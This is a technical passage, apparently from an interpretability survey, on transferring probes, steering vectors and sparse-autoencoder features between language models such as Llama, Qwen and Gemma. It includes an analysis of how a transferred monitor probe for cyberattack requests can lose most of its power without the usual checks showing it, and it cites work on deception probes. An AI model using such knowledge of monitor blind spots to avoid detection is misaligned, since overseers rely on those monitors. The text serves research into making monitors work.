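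A better test is to hold out some texts and measure how well the moved probe reproduces the original probe's scores in A on them. The R² of a whole map averages over thousands of coordinates, most of them irrelevant to the probe, so a map with a low R² may still carry one probe well, and the reverse can also happen. The owner can also choose α for this probe alone.

The choice between moving a probe and training a new one depends mostly on what data is available. If the original labelled texts survive, it is simplest to run B on them and train a new probe. This takes one pass through B and no new labels, and the new probe doesn't carry over the old one's mistakes. Moving the probe makes sense when the labelled texts are private or lost, when someone has published only the probe's weights, or when labels are scarce and unlabelled texts are plentiful.

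In that last case, scores can be more informative than labels. Suppose half the texts in a set have the property and B's best linear probe would detect it with an AUROC of 0.97. A linear fit to the yes-or-no labels then leaves about 36% of their variance unexplained, however many texts there are. If B's hidden states predict 92% of the variance in A's scores, a linear fit to the scores leaves only 8% unexplained. The error in the fitted weights depends on the ratio of unexplained to explained variance, so each scored text is worth about six labelled ones if the classes are roughly Gaussian. This advantage eventually disappears because, with enough data, the moved probe becomes a faithful copy of A's probe, including its errors, while a new probe trained on labels becomes the best linear probe for B.

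That calculation also assumes that half the texts have the property. In a pile of neutral text, hardly any do.

### Concepts that neutral text rarely contains

Ridge regression shrinks the map more along directions in which the fitting texts vary less. Let S be the sum of the squares of the texts' coordinates along a direction in the input model's hidden states, measured from their average. Ridge with penalty α keeps a fraction S/(S + α) of the map along that direction, at least when the coordinates along it are uncorrelated with those along the others.

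With 10,000 neutral texts and α = 100, an ordinary direction, in which the hidden states have variance 1, has S = 10,000, and ridge keeps 99%. But perhaps only one of those texts moves the hidden state along a direction that responds to requests for help with a cyberattack. If that shift is 3 units, S is 9 and ridge keeps about 8%.

This can make a monitor useless. Suppose A's probe puts a weight of 1 on that direction, and its other weights make the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 among harmless texts. In A, an attack prompt raises the score by 3, which is six standard deviations, and the AUROC is practically 1. In B, the moved probe raises it by only about 0.25, or half a standard deviation, because the move preserved the other weights but lost most of the weight on that direction. The AUROC falls to about 0.64.

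The usual checks on the map would not catch this. In a model of width 4,000, the rare direction accounts for 9 of about 40 million units of squared variation, so it has no visible effect on R². For the same reason, choosing α on held-out neutral texts only finds the value that works best for ordinary prose.

Dropping the penalty adds much more error to a mapped steering vector than to a probe. With σ = 0.3, the single cyberattack text would fix the probe's weight along that direction to within about 0.1, because only the error in one score matters. A mapped steering vector includes the noise in all 4,000 of B's coordinates. That noise has a total length of about 19, roughly six times the signal of 3. So a much smaller α is reasonable for a single probe if there is reason to think the concept is rare in the fitting texts.

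The better remedy is to add texts that contain the concept. With 300 attack prompts among the 10,000 texts, S rises to about 2,700 and ridge keeps 96%. These texts need no exact labels, but whoever fits the map has to know roughly where to find them, and so does a developer who refits it after fine-tuning. An auditor looking for a behaviour that nobody has described yet has no such texts to add. If a concept never appears in the fitting texts, a probe for it will transfer badly, and nothing in the fit will show it.

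### Letting the vocabulary supply the pairs

If two models share a tokenizer, each token has an unembedding in both, which gives another source of matched pairs without any text. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) sampled 100,000 tokens and used least squares to fit a linear map from one model's unembeddings to the other's. (GPT-2, one of their two test families, has only about 50,000 tokens, so that number must refer to Llama 3.) They then multiplied steering vectors by this map and added the results to the second model.

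When the map is fitted to token pairs, each token counts once, so a word that rarely occurs in Wikipedia weighs as much as "the". This makes the problem of rare concepts less severe. Some of the pairs are useless, however. Lee and colleagues note that certain tokens are in the vocabulary but were probably missing from the training data, so their vectors may still be close to their random starting values.

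Under the theorem, a map fitted on unembeddings is right for probes but wrong for steering vectors. An unembedding works like a probe, since its dot product with the final hidden state gives a score. If M maps hidden states from A to B, the scores stay the same only if the inverse transpose of M maps the unembeddings, apart from a constant vector added to all of them, which the softmax ignores. The fitted map therefore estimates the inverse transpose, but a steering vector has to be mapped by M.

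In the copy of the toy model with the first coordinate doubled, the unembeddings must have their first coordinate halved to keep the logits the same. They become (0.5, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no" and (−0.5, 1) for "perhaps". In the original model, the steering vector (1, 1) raises the logits of "yes" and "no" by 1 each and leaves "perhaps" unchanged. The steering law turns this vector into (2, 1), which has the same effect in the copy. The map fitted from the unembeddings instead turns it into (0.5, 1), which raises "no" by 1 but "yes" by only 0.25, and also raises "perhaps" by 0.75.

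The two maps agree when M is a rotation or reflection, because such a matrix equals its own inverse transpose. If M also stretches every direction by the same factor, the maps differ only in scale, and adjusting the steering strength can correct for that. So the method should work for models whose geometry is nearly the same up to rotation.

Lee and colleagues found evidence that this holds within some model families. In each model, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors for the same 20,000 tokens, then correlated the results across models. An exact rotation would give a correlation of 1. Correlations were high for most pairs of models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, and low for Gemma 2 models. The larger Llama models store separate vectors for reading and predicting tokens, and only the predicting vectors matched well across sizes.

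The steering results are consistent with this. Lee and colleagues took vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate reward, from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and used them to steer the 8-billion-parameter model. Each test question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. As they increased the strength of the vector, the probability of that answer in most cases changed much as it did with the large model's own vector. In GPT-2 models, they subtracted a toxicity vector while the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The transferred vectors mostly reduced toxicity about as much as the models' own vectors did.

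They explain the success by what steering does to the output. Adding a token's unembedding to the final hidden state makes that token more likely, and because each layer adds its result to a running sum, a vector added earlier partly survives to the end. The tokens nearest to a steering vector often relate to its concept. After the move from the 8-billion to the 3-billion model, the vector for immediate reward lay close to tokens such as "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate". This plausibly explains why the intended tokens become more likely, but it doesn't cover the side effects on all the other tokens, which is where the toy example went wrong. It also explains little about how a vector added halfway through the network affects the layers between there and the output.

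Lee and colleagues report results only for the direct map, so their experiments don't measure how much the choice of law matters. One could make the comparison with little work by fitting a map in the opposite direction, from the target's unembeddings to the source's, and transposing it. By the theorem, the transpose is the map a steering vector needs, and this method works even when the two models differ in width.

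## Truthfulness and sentiment directions moved between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Lee and colleagues moved steering vectors using only one of the laws. Sadeghi and Becker tried both laws on both probes and steering vectors, for the same concepts and between the same models. They took the laws from *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, which moved probes between one pair of models and steering vectors between another, so its experiments could not compare the two.

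Sadeghi and Becker used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They worked at one layer in each model, layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. For truthfulness, they paired each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA with each of that question's reference answers, both true and false, which gave 5,882 pairs. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They computed the directions from about half of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

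The experiments first required choosing which vector to move, because the best probe for a concept and the best steering vector for it can point in quite different directions.

### The best probe and the best steering vector within one model

The mean difference doesn't account for how much hidden states vary within each group. Suppose true and false answers differ by 3 units in each of two coordinates, and the standard deviation within each group is 6 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. With Gaussian scores, a probe along the mean difference (1, 1) has an AUROC of only 0.76 because the first coordinate is so noisy. The Fisher discriminant divides each coordinate's difference by its variance within the groups, which gives weights proportional to (1, 36) and an AUROC of 0.98. But a push along (1, 36) moves the hidden state almost entirely along the second coordinate. If the model's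 later layers respond to both coordinates, the push misses about half of the difference between true and false answers.

In general the discriminant is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states within the groups. With several thousand coordinates and fewer examples, Σ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker added a multiple of the identity matrix:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

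When λ is small, the direction corrects heavily for variation within the groups. As λ grows, it turns toward the mean difference. The experiments used 13 values of λ, from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, and the mean difference itself. Here τ is the average within-group variance per coordinate, which is about 0.01 in Llama and several thousand in Gemma.

Each direction served as both a probe and a steering vector. Steering for truthfulness was measured by the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of the true answer and the most likely false one. Steering for sentiment was measured by the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after "Overall, the experience was". Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so all directions were compared at the same side effect, which was the shift in the model's predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, in KL divergence.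 A modest push along the mean difference set the reference shift, and every other direction's effect was taken at the strength that produced the same shift.

The best probe was not the best steering vector for either concept in any of the three models. AUROC was highest at τ or 3τ, while steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at τ had an AUROC of at least 0.96 but moved the answer gap only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. Gemma's mean difference was nearly useless as a truthfulness probe, with an AUROC of 0.596, but adding it still widened the answer gap by 0.56 nats, which multiplies the odds of the true answer against the most likely false one by about 1.75.

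The angle between the probes and the mean difference explains most of this. The good probes had a cosine of 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference, and at a fixed side effect one could push only 1.3–1.5 times as hard along them as along the mean difference. If only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes behaviour, the cosines and side effects are enough to predict the whole steering curve. These predictions correlated with the measured curves at 0.91–1.00.

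The split appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept when the measurements were repeated at ten depths. Its size depends on the texts. On sentiment, the best probe at first steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better. But the probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only 24. When both used the same prompts, the advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma, and the direction at τ steered only 22–54% as strongly as the mean difference.

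Other tasks show the same gap between decoding and steering. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), a linear probe could tell correct from incorrect reasoning on an arithmetic search task, but steering along correctness directions brought no consistent improvement. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which a vector made a Llama model name a country's capital with 88% accuracy, but applying the model's unembeddings to the hidden state recovered the capital only about 6% of the time.

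### What survived the move

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their ridge maps on 12,800 texts, using 6,400 Wikipedia sentences once in full and once cut in half. They used no text about truth or sentiment in the fit. For each ordered pair of models (A, B), they moved A's probe to B by the probe law and A's mean difference to B by the steering law, then compared each with B's own version.

A moved probe is scored by its above-chance AUROC as a share of that of the target model B's own probe. Qwen's own truthfulness probe has an AUROC of 0.961, which is 0.461 above chance. Llama's probe kept 81% of that when moved to Qwen, so its AUROC there is about 0.87. A moved mean difference is scored by its steering effect as a share of the effect of B's own mean difference, at the side-effect level fixed for B.

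The table gives both scores, along with the R² on the concept texts for the map used in each move. Moving a probe from Llama to Gemma uses the map that predicts Llama's hidden states from Gemma's, while moving a steering vector from Llama to Gemma uses the map that predicts Gemma's from Llama's. The last two columns are controls that move the probe by the steering law and by a Procrustes rotation, respectively.

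| Move | R² of probe's map | Probe kept | R² of vector's map | Steering kept | Probe kept, steering law | Probe kept, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama → Qwen | 0.14 | 81% | 0.16 | 64% | 62% | 80% |
| Truthfulness, Llama → Gemma | 0.15 | 89% | 0.26 | 44% | 10% | 89% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen → Llama | 0.16 | 83% | 0.14 | 54% | 74% | 83% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen → Gemma | 0.13 | 88% | 0.25 | 53% | 10% | 90% |
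| Truthfulness, Gemma → Llama | 0.26 | 91% | 0.15 | 62% | 83% | 93% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma → Qwen | 0.25 | 89% | 0.13 | 69% | 87% | 90% |
| Sentiment, Llama → Qwen | 0.24 | 89% | 0.33 | 93% | 84% | 95% |
| Sentiment, Llama → Gemma | 0.23 | 86% | 0.47 | 72% | −10% | 57% |
| Sentiment, Qwen → Llama | 0.33 | 91% | 0.24 | 65% | 86% | 95% |
| Sentiment, Qwen → Gemma | 0.28 | 91% | 0.37 | 70% | 17% | 76% |
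| Sentiment, Gemma → Llama | 0.47 | 91% | 0.23 | 70% | 86% | 93% |
| Sentiment, Gemma → Qwen | 0.37 | 91% | 0.28 | 81% | 85% | 93% |

Probes kept 81–91% and mean differences 44–93%. The probe kept the larger share in eleven of the twelve cases, all except sentiment moved from Llama to Qwen.

This comparison favors the probes because AUROC has a ceiling. Near it, a probe can lose much of its separation with only a small drop in AUROC. A fairer measure is d′, the distance between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread within each group. When Sadeghi and Becker recomputed the results with d′, moved probes kept 65–79% of their original value. This was still a larger share than the mean difference kept in nine of twelve cases, including all six for truthfulness.

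The loss is even larger when few false alarms are acceptable. If the scores for true and false answers are normally distributed with equal variance, Qwen's own truthfulness probe catches about 57% of false answers while wrongly flagging 1% of true ones, and the probe from Llama catches about 24% at the same false alarm rate. These figures also require resetting the threshold in Qwen, because AUROC and d′ don't change when every score shifts by the same amount.

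Sadeghi and Becker fixed a rule for classifying the cases before running the experiments. A share of at least 80% counted as strong and a share below 50% as weak. Only one case, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma, combined a strong probe with a weak steering vector. Two sentiment cases, Llama to Qwen and Gemma to Qwen, were strong on both. The other nine were inconclusive. On the d′ scale no probe reaches 80%, so all twelve cases would have been inconclusive under the same rule. The cases are also far from independent, because each of the three models is the source or the target in eight of the twelve.

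The result was clearer for a third concept, "unknown". Its probes and steering vectors were built from PopQA, a set of factual questions on which the models often answer that they don't know. The moved probes kept 82–92% of the target's d′. The moved steering vectors, which were mean differences, kept 30–79% of the rise in abstentions on questions that the model had been answering wrongly and inconsistently. Probes did better in all six pairs on either scale.

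### What happens under the wrong law

A truthfulness probe moved from Llama to Qwen kept 81% of its above-chance AUROC under the probe law and 62% under the steering law, a smaller gap than one might expect. Probes moved into Gemma by the steering law performed near chance. They kept 10%, 10%, −10% and 17% of their above-chance AUROC, which corresponds to AUROCs between about 0.45 and 0.58.

A likely reason is that Gemma's hidden states vary enormously along a few directions that have little to do with either concept. That would explain why the mean difference is a poor probe in Gemma, while a probe that corrects for within-group variation reaches 0.97. Suppose Gemma stretches one of Llama's directions tenfold. The probe law divides the probe's weight on that direction by 10. The steering law multiplies it by 10, which makes it 100 times too large, so variation along that direction dominates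 the score. Going from Gemma to Llama, the steering law makes the same weight 100 times too small. This does little harm if the direction carried little of the concept. Consistent with this, probes moved out of Gemma by the wrong law kept 83–87%.

Steering vectors showed the opposite pattern from probes. Gemma's mean differences had at most 7% of the target's own steering effect when moved into Llama and Qwen by the probe law, and in the worst case slightly reversed it, but they kept 62–81% when moved by the steering law. The steering law did better in all twelve cases, though only narrowly for truthfulness from Llama to Qwen (64% against 61%).

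A rotation doesn't stretch the space, so the two laws give the same vector under it. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a rotation by Procrustes on the same neutral texts. In ten cases it carried probes about as well as the ridge maps did. It did worse in the two cases that moved sentiment probes into Gemma, keeping 57% and 76% where the ridge maps kept 86% and 91%. Stretching seems to matter most for moves into Gemma. A rotation has about half as many parameters to estimate as a ridge map, which probably helps when there are only about three texts per coordinate. Sadeghi and Becker didn't steer with the rotated vectors, so this control covers only probes.

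### How a map with an R² of 0.15 can carry a probe

The maps explained 48–70% of the variation in hidden states on held-out neutral text but only 13–47% on the concept texts. Some of that drop may not mean the maps got worse, because R² compares a map's error with the total variation in the texts. An error of 0.4 gives an R² of 0.6 when the total variation is 1, but only 0.2 when the texts vary half as much. The truthfulness texts all have the same question-and-answer format, so they probably vary less than random Wikipedia sentences. A constant error also lowers R² without changing the ranking of the texts, and the shared format could cause such an error by moving every hidden state in the same direction. But Wikipedia sentences differ from Yelp reviews in subject and tone, so some of the drop is presumably real.

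A probe needs only one direction. In a model of width 4,000, a map that predicted this direction exactly and missed everything else would have an R² of 0.00025 if the direction held an average share of the variation. The best probes also avoid noise by favouring directions in which hidden states vary little, and errors in those directions barely affect R². Popular measures of similarity between networks have the same limitation. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey et al., 2024) shows that two of them, centered kernel alignment and canonical correlation analysis, measure how well the optimal linear readouts of two systems agree on average over many possible tasks. That average can be low even when the readouts for one task agree well.

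Map quality still seems to matter a little. In the table, the four probes whose maps had an R² of 0.16 or less kept 85% on average, and the five with an R² of 0.26 or more all kept 91%. But all four low-R² probes were for truthfulness and most of the other five were for sentiment, so the concept could explain the difference equally well.

It is less clear what a moved probe measures. Apart from the choice of penalty, moving a probe from A to B is equivalent to fitting a regression that predicts, from B's hidden states, the scores A's probe gives to Wikipedia sentences. Hardly any of those sentences are false answers to trick questions, so the scores must vary for some other reason. The move works to the extent that this variation also separates true TruthfulQA answers from false ones.

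Wording is one candidate. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple classifier six features of each answer, such as its length, number of negations and amount of hedging, but not the question. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.715 on the version of TruthfulQA that pairs one true answer with one false one. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. Language models surely encode negation, and Wikipedia contains many negations. Namjoo and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the questions concern common misconceptions and "no" is often the right reply.

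Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe with a floor, the score that simple inputs such as surface wording achieve. With the floor at 0.715 instead of 0.5, truthfulness probes moved between models kept about 64–83% of their above-floor score, rather than 81–91%. This estimate is rough because the 0.715 floor comes from a different selection of TruthfulQA answers, but it suggests that wording accounts for some but not all of the transfer.

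Deception probes also depend on the form of the prompt. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe that detects deception across model families. When the honest prompts were padded with filler to the length of the lying prompts, the probe still transferred between languages, but its transfer between model families became more fragile.

Moving a probe to another model also can't widen what it detects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statement generalised well to the other types, but probes trained on sycophantic lies did not generalise to those statements. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most probes for truthful answers failed to transfer between seven datasets. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness only on TruthfulQA, so a probe that keeps 90% of its performance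 there after a move between models may do badly on another dataset, even in its original model.

### Whether the models agree more on reading than on changing

Sadeghi and Becker conclude that, under their maps, the models "agree more on how a concept is read than on how it is changed". They add that the maps may cause part of the steering loss. This possibility leaves their conclusion unproven.

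A noisy map harms a steering vector more than a probe, because the mapped vector includes the errors in all of the target model's coordinates. After rescaling to a fixed length, those errors make the useful part smaller. In ten of the twelve cases, the mapped mean difference had a cosine of 0.53–0.81 with the target's own. If only the part along the target's own mean difference steers, a cosine of 0.6 means about 60% of the effect at equal strength, which is in the range that the moved vectors achieved. So a poor map could produce the same loss even between two models that used a concept identically.

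The comparison also depends on which direction is moved. The headline figures compare the best probe with the mean difference, which isn't always the best steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker also moved the direction at 10τ as both probe and steering vector. For truthfulness, it kept close to 100% of its steering effect in three of the six pairs and 40–50% in the other three. The result reverses when Gemma's mean difference is used in both roles. It had an AUROC of only 0.52–0.58 as a probe in Llama and Qwen, because it was already a poor probe in Gemma, yet it kept 62–81% of its steering effect.

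Successful steering isn't good evidence of a shared direction either. The sentiment vectors moved into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, no better than vectors made from shuffled labels, but still had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker argue that this is because most of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions that don't carry sentiment. The moved vectors agreed better with Gemma's directions at smaller λ. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that this kind of ambiguity is general, with many different vectors at one layer having indistinguishable effects on behaviour. In their tests, orthogonal perturbations steered nearly as well.

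Better maps would help separate the two explanations for the steering loss. By the least-squares formula, the error in a mapped vector is still falling at 36,000 pairs, nearly three times as many as Sadeghi and Becker used. Someone could refit the maps on 100,000 texts, including reviews and question-answer pairs, and move the same vectors again. If the steering effect rose toward that of the target model's own vectors, the original loss came from the maps. If the vectors still lost a third of their effect, it would be more plausible that the models differ in how they use the concept.

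## Probes, steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder features moved from small models to large ones

The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models compared above come from different companies but are about the same size. A developer may also want to move probes, steering vectors or sparse-autoencoder features from a small model to a larger one in the same family, because experiments on the small model take much less compute. Such models usually share a tokenizer and similar training data, which should make their hidden states easier to match. But the larger model has wider hidden states and predicts text better, so the theorem's conditions can't all hold.

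### What a map between unequal widths can carry

Hidden states have 2,304 coordinates in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. A linear map from the smaller space to the larger one can reach at most 2,304 dimensions, so it misses at least 1,280 and can't be invertible. The small model's hidden states can all be mapped into the larger space and back unchanged, but the large model's can't all be recovered after being mapped into the smaller space, because some different hidden states land on the same point.

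The theorem cannot apply to two models of different widths. The log-ratios log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) form a table with a row for each text x and a column for each token y. Each entry is the dot product of a hidden state and a difference of unembeddings, so under the diversity condition the rank of the table (its number of linearly independent rows) equals the model's width. Two models with equal outputs have the same table, so if their widths differ, the wider one must fail the diversity condition.

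If the narrower model meets the condition, its hidden state is still an exact linear function of the wider model's, because the log-ratios determine the narrower model's hidden state and are linear functions of the wider model's. The wider model's hidden state need not be a linear function of the narrower model's.

Suppose a wider copy of the toy model has a third hidden coordinate that no unembedding reads. The text with hidden state (2, 1) might have (2, 1, 5) in the wide model, with the same probabilities. Dropping the last coordinate recovers the small model's hidden state. The probe (1, −1) becomes (1, −1, 0) and gives the same scores. The steering vector (1, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0) and changes the logits in the same way. But no vector from the small model can read or change information that the wide model stores only in its third coordinate.

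In principle, then, transfer from a small model to a large one is easier than the reverse. But real small and large models have different outputs, and researchers usually match their middle layers, so this exact result doesn't apply to any of the experiments below.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long dictionary. Researchers train one on the hidden states of a single model at a single layer. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, has an activation

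f_i = σ(e_i · h + β_i)

where σ sets most activations to zero, for instance by keeping only the 64 largest. The SAE then rebuilds the hidden state as the sum of f_i v_i over all features, plus a constant vector c. An SAE for a model of width 768 might have 32,768 features. The hope is that each one matches something a person would recognise, such as French text or the last comma in a list. The encoder vector e_i works like a probe, and the decoder vector v_i works like a steering vector, so moving an SAE to another model takes both laws.

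### Two maps trained together

The two laws that Sadeghi and Becker tested come from work on SAEs by Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They trained an upward map from the small model A to the large model B together with a downward map from B to A:

up(h) = M↑h + b↑, down(h) = M↓h + b↓

Their loss adds four squared errors: up(h_A) against h_B, down(h_B) against h_A, and the two round trips, down(up(h_A)) against h_A and up(down(h_B)) against h_B. They tried several weights for the round trips and settled on 1. They fitted the maps on 180,000 samples from OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages.

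The round-trip terms matter when someone moves a probe w and a steering vector v together. In B, their dot product is (M↓ᵀw) · (M↑v) = w · (M↓M↑v). If M↓M↑ is the identity, the steering vector raises the probe's score by the same amount in both models. Separate regressions don't guarantee this, because each one shrinks its map when the data are noisy. For example, if a coordinate has variance 1 in both models and a correlation of 0.8 between them, both regressions give it a slope of 0.8. The moved vector then raises the moved probe's score by only 64% of the original amount.

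A's SAE can be applied to B by mapping B's hidden state down to A's space, running the SAE and mapping the result back up. Because the maps down and up are affine, these steps are equivalent to a single SAE for B with encoder vectors M↓ᵀe_i and decoder vectors M↑v_i. The offsets b↑ and b↓ change only the constants β_i and c.

Chen and colleagues tested the maps themselves by running one model up to a middle layer, mapping its hidden states and having the other model finish the prediction from them. The table gives the average next-token loss in nats (lower is better).

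| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, down and back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

The paper concludes that the stitched models come close to the originals and that the weaker model sets the limit. That fits GPT-2, where the stitched pair does as well as the small model. But the stitched Gemma pair is 0.76 nats worse than Gemma-2-2B alone, so it typically gives the correct next token less than half the probability that Gemma-2-2B does. Mapping the large model's hidden states to the small model's width and back raises the loss much less, but this is a weaker test. It requires only that those hidden states lie mostly in a 2,304-dimensional subspace, and the small model might not use that subspace for the same things.

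### What moved well and what did not

Without further training, the moved SAEs reconstructed hidden states worse than the originals did. In the Pythia pair, the original SAE left 17% of the variance in the small model's hidden states unexplained, and the moved one left 52% in the large model's. For the Gemma pair, the figures were 21% and 42%. Part of the reason is that the moved directions all lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the small model's hidden states.

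The moved SAE weights made a good starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE that started from them reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than one trained from scratch. That figure includes the maps, which take roughly 1% of the computation of a full SAE training run. The saving assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. Training that SAE takes about two-thirds as much computation as training the large one from scratch, which is more than the moved weights save. Fitted curves for Pythia and GPT-2 also show the loss falling faster with computation when training starts from scratch, so the advantage of the moved weights shrinks as computation increases.

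Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary linear probe moved from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M was, on average over eight classification datasets, about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. They also tried sparse probes, which use only 1 to 50 sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features. Without retraining, the moved sparse probes beat probes built on random features on most datasets, but they did badly on the datasets about programming languages and natural languages. Retraining the final classifier on the same moved features brought accuracy close to that of probes on the large model's own SAE. So the features still carried the information, but the old classifier's weights no longer suited them. Retraining requires labeled data, which moving a probe was meant to avoid.

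For steering, they took a vector for each of twenty European languages from Gemma-2-2B and used it to make Gemma-2-9B answer 163 English prompts in that language. The vectors were mean differences between text in the language and English text. Moved vectors produced the target language in 22% of answers on average, and the large model's own vectors did so in 32%. The average hides a sharp split:

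| Language | Large model's own vector | Vector from the small model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |

Six languages exceeded 50% with the moved vector, and twelve stayed at or below 4%. In French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the moved vector far outperformed the large model's own, which barely worked, so the gap reflects a weak baseline more than good transfer. The paper's summary plot also makes the method look better than it is, because it caps the ratio of moved to own performance at 1. It therefore counts Romanian as perfect transfer, though the moved vector scored 1% and the large model's own scored 0%.

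Transfer from the large model to the small one is easier to interpret, because the small model's own vectors all worked to some extent. They produced the target language in 54% of answers on average, compared with 29% for vectors moved from the large model. The rate for Hungarian fell from 72% to 6%, and the rate for Latvian from 50% to zero.

Transfer was better for languages that appear more often in OpenWebText, an English web corpus with little Latvian. Regression theory predicts worse transfer for concepts that are rare in the fitting texts. Vectors for formatting instructions, moved between the instruction-tuned versions of the two models, also did worse than the language vectors. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the special tokens that mark chat turns, since the steering vectors came from hidden states at those tokens and the maps were fitted without them.

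Chen and colleagues also sorted SAE features into structural and semantic ones. For each sentence, another language model wrote five versions with the same grammar but different content, so that a sentence about buying fruit became one about fostering animals. Features that were active on every version counted as structural, and the rest as semantic. They then measured how well each feature's contribution to predicting the next token correlated between the two models. In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while most semantic features transferred either well or badly, with few in between. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions in a larger model may represent increasingly specific meanings. If so, a monitor for a narrow subject would be harder to find in the small model than one for grammar or style. However, the semantic category also includes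 any structural feature that was inactive on even one version of a sentence.

A few features kept a known mechanical role when moved to a larger model. Two features in GPT-2 small write mostly to directions that barely affect which token scores highest, and help set how confident the model is. Both kept this property. Another feature, which turns off an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in a text), still did so in GPT-2 medium but also turned on a different one.

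### The transferability hypothesis

Bello and colleagues base their hypothesis on a universal space of features shared by all models trained on the same data. They treat each model's hidden state as a projection of one universal vector z, so that h_A = P_A z and h_B = P_B z, apart from constants. To get from A to B, they estimate z by applying the pseudo-inverse of P_A to h_A, and then apply P_B. They assume the universal space has more dimensions than either model's hidden state, so the pseudo-inverse can't restore what P_A discarded. Their derivation is therefore exact for every z only if B discards everything A discards. A larger model presumably keeps more, so the argument is weakest for moves from small models to large ones.

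They tested it on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and fitted the maps on ten million tokens of The Pile, a public collection of training text. For the instruction-tuned versions, a third of the text was chat. They say they chose layers at similar relative depths, but their maps connect layer 20 of 26 in the small model to layer 20 of 42 in the large one. Chen and colleagues matched layer 20 to layer 33.

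One piece of evidence for the hypothesis doesn't hold up. The paper used published SAEs for the two models and predicted the 2B model's 16,384 decoder vectors from the 9B model's by least squares. The total error was about 114, much less than for random matrices, and the paper calls this strong evidence of a linear relation. If each decoder vector has length 1, as is usual, the 16,384 vectors have a Frobenius norm of 128, so an error of 114 leaves 79% of their squared length unexplained. Regression on 3,584 unrelated predictors would leave about 78%. The random matrices probably had larger errors because their entries were larger. The regression also paired feature i in one SAE with feature i in the other, although separately trained SAEs have no common numbering.

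The steering experiments are slightly more persuasive. Vectors taken from the small model made the large one write about dogs, write in French or use capital letters. Mapping SAE activations to the large model's hidden states steered it better than mapping the small model's hidden states to them. In a refusal test with 15 prompts at each steering strength, moved and native vectors had similar effects.

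The largest test used 13 sets of two-option questions on traits such as narcissism and a preference for immediate reward. For each question, Bello and colleagues recorded the gap between the logits of the two options, once with the 9B model's own vector and once with the moved one. The average correlation between the two sets of gaps ran from 0.73 for immediate reward to 0.98 for the belief that no humans are watching. But both sets come from the same model answering the same questions, and the model already favors one option on each question, so a vector that barely changed the answers could also give a high correlation. Without a random vector for comparison, we can't tell from the 0.98 how much of the steering effect survived.

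### Whether the offset belongs in a steering vector

Their formula for the moved steering vector is Av + p, where A is the matrix and p the offset of the fitted map. The offset shouldn't be there. A steering vector v is the difference of two average hidden states, and mapping both averages adds p to each:

(A h⁺ + p) − (A h⁻ + p) = A(h⁺ − h⁻) = Av

Mapping a hidden state requires the offset because a hidden state is a position. A steering vector is a displacement, and adding the same offset to every position leaves displacements unchanged. Chen and colleagues drop the offset when they move steering vectors.

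The formula of Bello and colleagues maps a steering vector v to Av + p, so a zero vector, which should stay zero, becomes p. The same p is added to every vector, whatever its concept. If p is long relative to Av, the moved vectors all point in nearly the same direction. For example, if two concepts map to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the offset is (10, 10), the vectors become (11, 10) and (10, 11), with a cosine of 0.995. How much this mattered in their experiments depends on the relative lengths of p and Av. The dog and French examples suggest that p didn't overwhelm the concepts there. Steering with p alone would be a simple way to test its effect.

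### Transfer between families

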